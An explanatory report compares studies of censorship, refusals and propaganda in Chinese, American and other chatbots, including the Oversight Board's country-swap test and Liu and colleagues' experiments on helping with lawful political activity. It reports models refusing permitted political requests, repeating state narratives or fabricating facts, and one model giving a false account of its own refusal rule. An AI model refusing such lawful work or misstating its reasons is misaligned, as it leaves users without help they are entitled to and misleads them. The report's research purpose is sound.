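Pan and Xu drew their 145 questions from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and pages of the Chinese-language Wikipedia that China blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. Each question asks the model to describe something, usually a person, event, law or organisation. The subjects include the Tiananmen Square massacre, the mass detentions in Xinjiang, Xi Jinping and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

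The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2, plus OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Pan and Xu asked each model the questions in 100 separate conversations (fewer at each setting for Ernie Bot), because a model chooses its words partly at random and may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. They asked Ernie Bot only in Chinese and the other models in both Chinese and English.

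A program counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it did not convey the key components of the reference answer. The results in the table are for the Chinese-language questions and come from Pan and Xu's supplement. A range means the results varied with the model's settings.

| Model | Refused | Completely inaccurate | Completely inaccurate, as a share of questions answered |
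|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (2023) | 60% | 8% | 21% |
| DeepSeek (2025) | 36% | 21–23% | 34–36% |
| Ernie Bot (2023) | 32% | 18% | 26% |
| ChatGLM (2023) | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| Llama 2, two versions (2023) | 1–3% | Not scored | Not scored |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2% | 10–11% | 10–11% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 0% | 6–7% | 6–7% |

Refusal rates were 10% to 60% for the Chinese models and 0% to 2.8% for the American ones. The groups differed less in accuracy, and their ranges overlapped. The rate of complete inaccuracy was about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and about 6% to 10% for OpenAI's, with GPT-4 slightly worse than BaiChuan and ChatGLM. Only Ernie Bot and DeepSeek were less accurate than GPT-3.5 by a statistically significant margin. The automatic scoring agreed with human judges only 83% of the time, so a difference of two or three points means little.

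BaiChuan refused most often but had the lowest inaccuracy rate of the four Chinese models, partly because answering fewer questions gave it fewer chances to be wrong. The last column therefore shows inaccuracy as a share of answers, excluding refusals, assuming that Pan and Xu calculated it as a share of all replies, as their figures suggest. On that basis, about a third of DeepSeek's answers missed the main facts, as did about a fifth of BaiChuan's, which was twice GPT-4's rate. ChatGLM still did no worse than GPT-4.

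About 60% of BaiChuan's replies were refusals, 8% missed the main facts and 32% conveyed them. For DeepSeek, the figures were about 36%, 22% and 42%, so it informed users more often than BaiChuan did but also misled them more often.

Pan and Xu sort the completely inaccurate answers into refutation (disputing that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist), avoidance (describing internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall) and fabrication (calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist). They don't report how often each type occurred, and some of the answers may have been true but beside the point, so DeepSeek's 22% rate of completely inaccurate answers is not a rate of false statements. That figure also excludes answers that got the main facts right but added something false.

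BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans, and then protests. It seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders and policies, or about historical events such as the Cultural Revolution. The other Chinese models followed a similar order.

### Could something other than censorship explain the gap?

Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, including those on Xi Jinping, the Great Chinese Famine and Orwell's novel, to test whether Chinese models did worse on every subject. The models should have done so if Chinese companies had simply built weaker models or designed them for customers with different interests. On the less sensitive questions, the difference in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller, and the answers were of similar length, apart from GPT-4o's,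 which were far longer.

This is good evidence against a general weakness, but it doesn't rule out gaps in the training text. Pan and Xu confirmed that these subjects were less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored search engine, had information about them. If a subject appears on Baidu, a Chinese model's training text probably covers it too. A protest that censors erased from the Chinese web could be missing from both Baidu and the training text.

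Comparing languages tests this explanation more directly, since a model's English training text could have covered the protest. The models refused more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that training text plays some part. But the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and American models.

Pan and Xu also compared models released before and after the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. The version of ChatGLM they tested, released before the rules, refused 10% of the questions, while the three later Chinese models refused 32% to 60%. American models changed little over the same period. This is consistent with the rules having increased refusals, but the comparison includes only one early Chinese model. ChatGLM also grew out of academic research, which might have made its developers less inclined to restrict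 it.

Pan and Xu do not make a causal claim because they observed only a few companies, whose models differed in many ways besides the law they operated under. Their results are also becoming outdated, since seven of the nine models date from 2023 and the questions from June of that year.

The researchers tested the models through APIs, so they may have missed restrictions that app users encounter. In manual checks, some questions led Ernie Bot to suggest changing the subject and starting a new conversation. The old conversation then disappeared from the user's history, so the user could no longer compare its answers with another source.

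### Fourteen models on 2,371 political figures

Pan and Xu asked only about China, so their results can't show whether models from other countries also have restrictions. Noels and colleagues asked each of 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel about 2,371 political figures from around the world, using the wording "tell me about". They asked in the six official languages of the United Nations (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), or in as many of them as the model supported.

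Of the 156,486 replies, 3.3% were refusals. Two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and YandexGPT, had very high refusal rates in Russian, and they refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the son of former American president Joe Biden, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page.

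Some models from other countries also refused more often when asked about people from their own countries. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen did this for Chinese figures. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, had the highest refusal rate of the Western models and refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Most of the other models showed no clear pattern of this kind.

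To find omissions, the researchers used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to check whether each description credited or blamed the person in relation to international crimes, human rights or the UN's development goals. They then applied the 80% rule for omissions to each kind of credit or blame. GPT-4o, for instance, left out at least one widely mentioned crime for 9% of the 310 people from developed countries (other than the United States) to whom the rule applied. Agreement among models shows what they usually mention, which may differ from what is true or important.

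The method works poorly when models disagree. The models agreed on at least one crime or act against crime for only 9 of the 57 people born in China, so a single omission changes a model's omission rate for this group by 11 percentage points. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude had high omission rates, but they also wrote shorter answers, which have to leave more out. Still, Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but often left out information about them, so a study that counted only refusals would have found it fairly open.

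Noels and colleagues excluded every answer that described the wrong person, so they could not count a fabrication as censorship. They had a model compare each description with a Wikipedia summary to check whether the two were broadly about the same person, and 8.8% of the replies failed. They reasoned that companies are unlikely to make their models invent things on purpose. That is plausible for most such errors, as when the Israeli model Jamba described a boxer instead of the Dmitry Pavlov on the list. But under this rule, an answer calling Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist would count as neither a refusal nor an omission.

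Smaller falsehoods would pass the check. For example, a biography of Dana Orvik, the invented minister, that blamed the resignation on poor health would still count as usable because it would be about the right person. This false explanation would not affect the score, although omitting the conviction might.

### Refusals and false answers from Russian chatbots

The Russian government may not have wanted the refusals that Noels and colleagues found, since a Russian official had complained about similar ones. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024) reports that Valery Fadeyev, the head of the Presidential Human Rights Council, said he was surprised that two Russian chatbots, Yandex's Alisa (also known as Alice) and VKontakte's Marusia, would not discuss the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, regions of eastern Ukraine, or the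 massacre of civilians in Bucha. Fadeyev noted that ChatGPT did answer. Companies may restrict more than officials ask when they are unsure what the law allows, so a refusal is weak evidence of a specific order.

By January 2026, Alice was answering questions in Russian about Russian war narratives, often falsely. Euronews (2026) describes a study by the research organisation Policy Genome that put seven such questions, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged, to Alice, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. The study used English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica.

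In English, Alice refused to answer six of the seven questions. In Russian, it refused none and repeated state propaganda in six of its seven answers, Res Publica reports. According to Ihor Samokhodskyi, who founded Policy Genome and led the study, the assistant told Russian-speaking users that Ukraine had started the war with Western backing and that the Bucha massacre was staged.

These results seem to conflict with those of Noels and colleagues, who found that YandexGPT refused most often when prompted in Russian. But Noels and colleagues tested an earlier model, YandexGPT 4 Lite, and asked for biographies, while Samokhodskyi asked about disputed events. Alice is also a consumer product, with its own instructions and possibly its own filters. Yandex may have changed its approach after 2024, but the two studies are too different to confirm this.

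With only seven questions, a single different answer would have changed Alice's score by 14 percentage points. The questions also concern only Russian narratives, so they cannot show whether any of the six chatbots repeats false claims made by Ukraine or its allies. Samokhodskyi writes in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda* that the study's goal was "not to prove intent or infer causality". The study still provides fairly direct evidence about accuracy, because the question of whether Bucha was staged has a well-documented answer.

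### Newer Chinese models and true criticism

Tests from 2026 show large differences among current Chinese models. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts based on 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, such as that the military violently suppressed the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. For comparison, it included 50 uncontroversial claims, such as that France hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics. It tested each claim with four differently worded English requests. A model counted as complying if its post kept the claim at full strength or made it stronger.

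| Model | Developer's country | Complied, uncontroversial claims | Complied, claims critical of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | China | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | United States | 95% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | United States | 98% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5 | United States | 70% | 83% |
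| Ministral 8B | France | 97% | 98% |

Compliance fell by only 7 points for GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, when the claims criticised China. It fell by 18 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 55 to 78 for DeepSeek's two models and Kimi K3. Part of Kimi's drop occurred because the API of its developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 requests about critical claims.

A model that is willing to comply may still be inaccurate, though. Ministral 8B complied with 98% of the requests about critical claims, but in the benchmark's main test, which used claims from state propaganda, it made 64% of the claims more harmful by adding details such as fake citations. Caution can also lower a model's compliance score. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with only 70% of the uncontroversial requests because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics, which the scoring model treated as weakening the claim.

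### Answers that turn to China when the question doesn't

CEIAS, a research institute in Slovakia, tested how Chinese models answer questions about other countries. In April 2026, it asked DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 about 40 topics, from cuisine to political opposition, in each of 36 countries and Taiwan. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi began with Australia, then moved on to the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party and its hopes for "a shared future for mankind".

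Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 by how far unnecessary material about China had displaced the country asked about. A score of 2 meant that this material had displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely dealt with the country and resembled Chinese official rhetoric. On politically sensitive topics in English, Kimi scored at least 2 in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter. Both models mostly stayed on the subject when the topic was food, geography or education. The topic affected the scores more than whether the country was friendly to China.

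On the ten topics with the most displacement, the rate of scores of at least 2 rose from 24% in English to 59% in Mandarin. Most of the increase came from three models:

- Kimi K2.5 rose from 41% to 83%.
- DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 35% to 75%.
- GLM-5 rose from 8% to 62%.
- Qwen 3.5 stayed at about 14%.

GLM-5 would look almost unrestricted if tested only in English, which is also a reason to be cautious about its successor's good result in *InfoOps Bench*.

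CEIAS found official framing most consistently in answers about Taiwan. It was significant in 81% of them, including answers to harmless questions. Qwen's answer to a question about Taiwan's national cuisine began by calling Taiwan an inalienable part of China, then described the food as part of Chinese cuisine.

These scores don't measure factual accuracy. An answer about American press freedom that was full of errors would score 0 if none of the errors brought in China, while one that recited true facts about Chinese policy would score 3. Still, an answer that barely mentions Australia fails to inform someone who asked about Australia. Readers can easily notice some of these failures, but they might mistake Beijing's position on Myanmar or Ukraine for that of the country they asked about.

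CEIAS tested only Chinese models, so its figures can't show how much they differ from models built elsewhere. It also asked each question only once per language and used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models hosted by various companies. Those companies may have added their own instructions, and CEIAS warns that the same models might behave differently elsewhere.

### Counting official narratives

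An American government test comes closer to measuring accuracy. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. CAISI tested three models from DeepSeek, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the test consisted of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations.

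TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 matched misleading official talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would therefore see these talking points about twice as often with DeepSeek as with an American model, but still infrequently.

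CAISI found a similar result in November 2025 when it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model aligned with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with very little alignment in Spanish or Arabic. These percentages can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's earlier ones because CAISI had expanded its list of questions and narratives. CAISI calls the score a measure of censorship, but it uses the word more loosely than Pan and Xu do. It counts repeated talking points, so refusing to answer would presumably not raise a model's score.

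Who runs the test also matters. When CAISI released the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His comment doesn't make the results wrong, but the test covers only Chinese narratives, so a low score for an American model doesn't show that it avoids repeating misleading claims by the US government.

CAISI has not reported similar figures for later Chinese models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro for capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026, citing reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on censorship and propaganda and asking whether it would test for them in future.

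In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reports putting more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to three Chinese companies' own chatbots, DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen. DeepSeek refused most often. Ernie and Qwen gave longer answers, some of them completely misleading. Qwen called reports of concentration camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation", and Ernie attributed the reports to hostile forces. As with BaiChuan and DeepSeek in Pan and Xu's test, the chatbot that refused most often was not the most misleading.

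RSF found almost the same answers in Mandarin, English, French and Japanese, while CAISI and CEIAS found large differences between languages. Filters in the companies' services might explain this discrepancy if they apply in every language. However, RSF reports examples and general impressions, gives no counts for each language, and includes no non-Chinese chatbot for comparison. It also has a stake in the subject, since one of its questions was about China's place in RSF's own press freedom ranking.

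### Limits of sorting models by country

Most of these studies group models by the country where the developer is based. Each group includes few companies, so one or two unusual models can decide the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They compared four Chinese models with four American ones on 58 harmful political requests, such as help with manipulating an election, and 58 harmful non-political requests of similar severity. Any company might make its model cautious about harmful requests in general, so they tested whether the models were more cautious about the political ones.

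The gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points larger for political requests than for non-political ones. To test whether chance could explain this difference, Liu and colleagues calculated it for all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four. About 24% of these divisions gave a difference at least as large, so chance could plausibly explain the result. Leaving out GPT-4o reduced the difference to 16.8 points, and leaving out Gemini as well reduced it to −0.9.

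Liu and colleagues' result is compatible with Pan and Xu's because the studies tested different requests. Pan and Xu asked for facts about China, while Liu and colleagues asked for help with authoritarian acts in general, which a well-behaved model from any country might refuse. Liu and colleagues' result shows that whether Chinese models refuse more depends heavily on which requests and models a researcher picks. News and research summaries can make the groups look more uniform than they are. CEIAS, for example, gives Pan and Xu's refusal rate for Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which leaves out ChatGLM at 10%.

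Counting only refusals can also hide differences. In another experiment, on lawful political activity, Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models often deflected when asked in Chinese, for instance by pointing the user to official channels without giving the requested help. Such replies made up 23% of the models' answers to political requests in Chinese and 2% in English. A program like Pan and Xu's, which looks for short apologies, would miss most of them.

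A comparison between countries measures the combined effect of the law and everything else that companies in one country share. Chinese developers work under the Interim Measures, but they may also use similar training text, hire from the same universities and learn from each other's models.

It can be unclear which country a model belongs to. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. Another model, distilled from the DeepSeek one (trained on its outputs), answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

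Copies of the same model can give different answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about sensitive Chinese topics. R1's answers differed markedly from the other models' answers, but the answers from a copy of R1 hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. On 100 questions about American politics, neither version stood out. The comparison measures how unusual an answer is, not whether it is wrong, and the paper notes that comparing against a set of Chinese models might have given a different result.

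## Tests that change only the country or political subject named

When two companies' chatbots give different answers, the companies' home countries are only one possible reason. A researcher can rule out most of the others by sending one model the same request twice, changing only the name of the country or political subject, and comparing the answers. The model's training and general caution are the same both times, so any difference beyond chance must come from the name.

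Suppose a chatbot refuses 30% of requests to criticise the government of Karsenia, an invented country, while another chatbot refuses 5%. The first chatbot may have a restriction on Karsenia, or it may refuse 30% of requests to criticise any government. A researcher could find out which is true by asking it to criticise other governments in the same words.

Swapping the country's name in a prompt can show that the name changed the answer, but not which of the model's associations with the name was responsible. A model will have learned to associate "Thailand" and "Britain" with different laws, different risks to protesters and different news coverage.

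### Ten models and ten countries

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test that changed only the country or political subject named in each question. The Board, which is funded by Meta, questioned ten models in March 2026 and published the results in July. Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI each made two of the models, and Meta and xAI made one each.

The Board chose five countries it called restrictive because they actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. It compared them with five places it called permissive, which lack such laws or hardly ever enforce them: Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each of the ten, it picked four targets: a high office such as "the King", a named person, an institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole.

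The Board wrote seven requests and sent each one five times for every combination of model and target. Of the 14,000 attempts, 476 failed for technical reasons, leaving 13,524 responses. All the requests were in English and came from an internet address in Australia.

| Type of request | What the model had to write | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | A protest flyer; a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
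| Opinion | A yes or no on whether the target has done a good job, whether there are good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it | 41% | 41% |
| Violence | An argument that violence against the target is justified; a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence | 94% | 92% |

Only the requests for criticism showed a clear difference. The Board counted a response as a refusal if the model declined, or if it wrote a flyer or poem that praised the target or stayed neutral. A program classified the responses, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 97% of a sample of 390, so scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 20 percentage points.

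After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Board also estimated that the odds of refusal (refusals divided by other responses) were 8.6 times as high for restrictive countries as for others, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide partly because the test covered only ten places.

Taiwan does not fit the pattern, because it had the fifth-highest refusal rate for criticism, above one of the restrictive countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of the requests to criticise Taiwanese targets and 7.5% of those about the other four permissive places. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, so its laws are unlikely to be the reason. Refusals may instead depend on how politically sensitive a subject is, and Taiwan is very sensitive because Beijing claims it.

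### Large differences between models

The averages hide a wide spread. The Board gives these refusal rates for flyers and limericks:

| Model | Developer | Permissive places | Restrictive places | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 16% | 59% | 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 0% | 30% | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1% | 30% | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 7% | 35% | 28 |
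| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4% | 30% | 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 23% | 24% | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Three American models had larger gaps than either DeepSeek model. Comparing only average refusals by developer origin could easily have hidden this, because GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast had almost no gap and would have lowered the American average.

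Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30% of the requests about restrictive countries, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. If Google had a company-wide rule against criticising these governments, or believed that a law required one, both models should have followed it. The difference probably arose from how Google trained each model, which would be consistent with an accident.

GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of the requests about restrictive countries and almost as many about permissive ones. The first figure alone could look like deference to the restrictive countries' governments, which is why the comparison within a model matters.

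The Board switched off the extra safety filters of the cloud services that hosted the models and told every model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The refusals therefore came from the models themselves, and the companies' apps may behave differently. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have released newer models since the test. The Board shortens model names, so its "Claude Sonnet 4" is version 4.5.

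The report has at least one apparent error. Its breakdown of refusals about Taiwan shows Gemini 3 Flash refusing a quarter of the requests, but the rest of the report shows it refusing none. Several rows seem to be labeled with the wrong model, though Claude Sonnet 4's row matches its overall refusal rate.

### Flyers against named leaders

The Board asked each model five times for a protest flyer about each leader. For each leader, the table shows how many of the five flyers each model did not produce.

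| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | Not given | 5 | 5 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
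| King Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only five attempts per leader, the difference between Ishiba and Boric is not meaningful, but a difference of five refusals to none is unlikely to be chance. The models' responses about Charles were very different from those about the other two kings, so a general restriction on criticizing monarchs doesn't fully explain the results.

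Speech laws explain only some of the results in the table. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting its president, and an Ankara court had blocked some of Grok's posts on that ground eight months before the test. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick still wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan.

The refusals often included a reason. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it could not write content that violates lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult a monarch. Llama 4 Maverick replied that criticising government leaders can be illegal in places including China. DeepSeek-V3 declined to write a flyer about the Saudi government, partly on the grounds that it might breach "international norms regarding interference in sovereign states".

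These explanations are poor evidence of the cause, as the Board warns, because a model has no access to a record of its training. Gemini may have mentioned lèse-majesté because Google trained it to respect Thai law, or because much of its training text about criticising the Thai king also mentioned lèse-majesté.

Some of the explanations were also false. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Erdoğan, its explanation was that the rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Yet it wrote every flyer requested against Trump and Charles. The explanation would mislead a user into thinking that the restriction applied equally to all political figures.

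### What "censorship by proxy" means

The Board calls its main concern "censorship-by-proxy", meaning that a model applies one country's speech restrictions to users in countries where the speech is legal. The Board gives the example of demonstrators in Brisbane, Australia, who want to protest about events in China or Saudi Arabia and find that a model is less likely to help them.

The term is looser than censorship in Pan and Xu's sense, because the Board found no government demand and says it cannot determine the cause. Nicolas Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from "inadequate due diligence rather than deliberate censorship". The Board suggests that models may have learned the pattern from their training text or safety training, or that companies may have worried about legal liability.

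The Brisbane example also goes beyond what was tested. The flyer request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, such as Thailand. It did not mention Australia, and a model does not normally receive the internet address a request comes from. A model could reasonably have treated the flyer as intended for Thailand, where handing it out could lead to prison. Some refusals did mention danger to the people involved.

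A better test of the Brisbane case would specify that the protest was in Brisbane. If the refusals then stopped, concern for the protesters' safety would be a likely explanation. If they continued, the Board's argument would be much stronger. The limerick requests partly avoid this problem because they do not mention a protest. Most of the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

The study tests whether models will write criticism, not whether the criticism is accurate. The Board did not check the claims in the flyers, so those by Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash may contain false accusations. These two models also complied most often with requests to write about violence. When asked to argue that violence against the authorities was justified, Gemini 3 Flash did so 46% of the time.

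### When the models gave opinions

The opinion questions come closer to testing what a user would learn. The models refused 41% of them for both groups of countries. When they did answer, they were more likely to say that users should support permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. The Board found no significant difference in their answers on whether a government had done a good job.

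Llama 4 Maverick showed both tendencies, which seem to conflict. Whenever it answered a question about whether users should support a target in a restrictive country, it said no, usually citing human rights. But it also said there were no good reasons to join protests against many of the same targets.

The reasoning the models wrote before answering suggests why. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive countries, 133 (57%) mentioned risk in that reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12%) in permissive countries. The Board scores each of these answers as favourable to the government, which is misleading when the model advised against protesting because the police might arrest the user.

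Most answers were a single word, which can mislead users. The question was whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and a dangerous protest can have very good reasons behind it. Someone who asks about a protest against the House of Saud and sees only "No" could conclude that the Saudi royal family has done nothing worth protesting about, so a refusal would be less misleading.

DeepSeek's models stood out on China. DeepSeek-V3 gave answers favourable to the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its responses to the three opinion questions. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of its 56 answers about China but only 2% of its 56 answers about Turkey. The questions were the same for both countries, so a general tendency to praise governments or answer "yes" alone can't explain R1's results.

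Grok 4 Fast showed nearly the opposite pattern, with negative answers about almost every subject. Its answers were favourable 2% of the time for China, 2% for Chile and 3% for the United States, so the China figure alone could make its answers look unusually critical of Beijing. Taiwan was an exception, at 49% favourable.

The overall opinion results depend heavily on a few models. Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4 Fast produced most of the difference on supporting governments, while Llama and the two DeepSeek models produced most of the difference on protests. Claude Opus 4 refused so many opinion questions that it had little effect on either difference.

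### Responses to the Board's study

The developers have said little in public about the findings. Tang (2026) reports in the Associated Press article *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the news agency emailed several AI companies about the study and got no immediate replies. A month later, Meta declined to comment to *Fortune*, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond, according to Osmonbekov. Without their comments, it is unclear whether any of them intended the differences.

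Clay Calvert, a commentator on free speech, views the study favourably in *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute. He highlights the models' 45% refusal rate for criticism of Chinese targets. He contrasts the study with a policy statement proposed by the US Federal Trade Commission on AI companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. He writes that all but one of the commission's examples are hypothetical, while the Board has data. But the commission is worried about distorted answers to factual questions, which the Board did not test.

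Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* is more sceptical about the Board's position. It notes that the Board has long wanted to advise companies other than Meta, that none has publicly shown interest, and that the Board has no formal way to influence the developers it tested. Because the Board hopes to advise AI companies, it has some interest in finding that they need advice.

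The Board's funding could also raise suspicion, because the Board tested a Meta model alongside those of Meta's competitors. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research, and it commissioned an outside review from Duco Advisors, a consulting firm. The results were also unfavorable to Meta, since Llama 4 Maverick had one of the largest gaps.

The Board wants companies to tell users when a legal restriction or government request has affected an answer, and to name the country and the restriction. It bases this recommendation on international human rights law. Such a notice would be more useful than Claude's invented rule about all political figures, but a company can write one only if it knows the restriction exists. If a model picked up the pattern by accident, its developer would first have to find it with a test like the Board's.

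### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented place

Liu and colleagues compared Chinese and American developers' models on harmful requests and found an 18.4-point difference that could easily have been due to chance. They got a much clearer result when they kept the model the same and changed only the place named.

The requests came from "an ordinary citizen" who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They covered 18 topics, such as pensions, voter identification and rules for online speech. Each topic had three versions: one set in two Chinese cities, one in two cities of a foreign democracy, and one in two invented towns. The pension request, for example, named Chengdu and Xi'an, then Paris and Toulouse, then Ashford and Northgate. The wording was identical apart from the place names and the name of the government.

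For each topic and place, the citizen either supported or opposed the government's policy, and wanted to organise others or to write something alone. This gave 216 political requests, which the researchers sent in English to ten models. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
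| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese models refused requests about China roughly 62 percentage points more often than requests about a foreign democracy. They refused requests about invented towns at close to the same rate as those about foreign democracies, which suggests that unfamiliar place names do not explain the higher refusal rate for China.

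Comparisons between companies can miss differences between individual models. Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, and DeepSeek refused similar shares of the requests about China (98.6% and 90.3%), but Doubao also refused 61.1% of the same requests about foreign democracies, compared with 11.1% for DeepSeek. Much of Doubao's refusal was general caution about political activity, while DeepSeek's was mostly specific to China.

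Two AI models scored the responses, and another automated step settled disagreements. People then scored a sample of 480 responses without seeing the models' labels. They also found a large gap, with refusal rates of 77.3% for China and 21.6% for foreign countries, so the finding does not depend on the automated scoring.

The American models also refused more often when the request was about China (22.9% versus 0%). Their developers do not release them under China's rules for chatbots, so those rules can't directly explain the gap. The models might have learned from their training text that political organising in China is dangerous, which would also fit the Board's results for American models.

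Liu and colleagues interpret the Chinese models' behaviour as sensitivity to their home country's politics. But all the real foreign places in their test were in democracies, so the results could also reflect caution about any authoritarian country. A version set in Russia or Saudi Arabia would help distinguish the two explanations.

The Board's figures suggest that both may apply to DeepSeek's models. China accounted for a fifth of the Board's requests about restrictive countries, so a model that refused every request to criticise Chinese targets and no others would have refused about 20% of them. DeepSeek-R1 refused 30% and DeepSeek-V3 refused 35%, so both models must also have refused some requests about Cambodia, Saudi Arabia, Thailand or Turkey.

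### Criticism and organising

Liu and colleagues also tested which kinds of political activity the models refused to help with. Earlier research on Chinese social media had found that censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. If Chinese models followed the same pattern, they would refuse to help with a petition drive more often than with a critical newspaper article, even if the petition supported the government.

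The four Chinese models did follow it on average. These refusal rates combine the requests about China, foreign democracies and invented places:

| Citizen's view of the policy | Writing alone | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Opposes the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by about 27 points, and asking for help opposing the government raised it by 15. The models refused to help organise support for the government more often than they refused to help someone write against it. A simple rule against criticism of the state would not produce this result.

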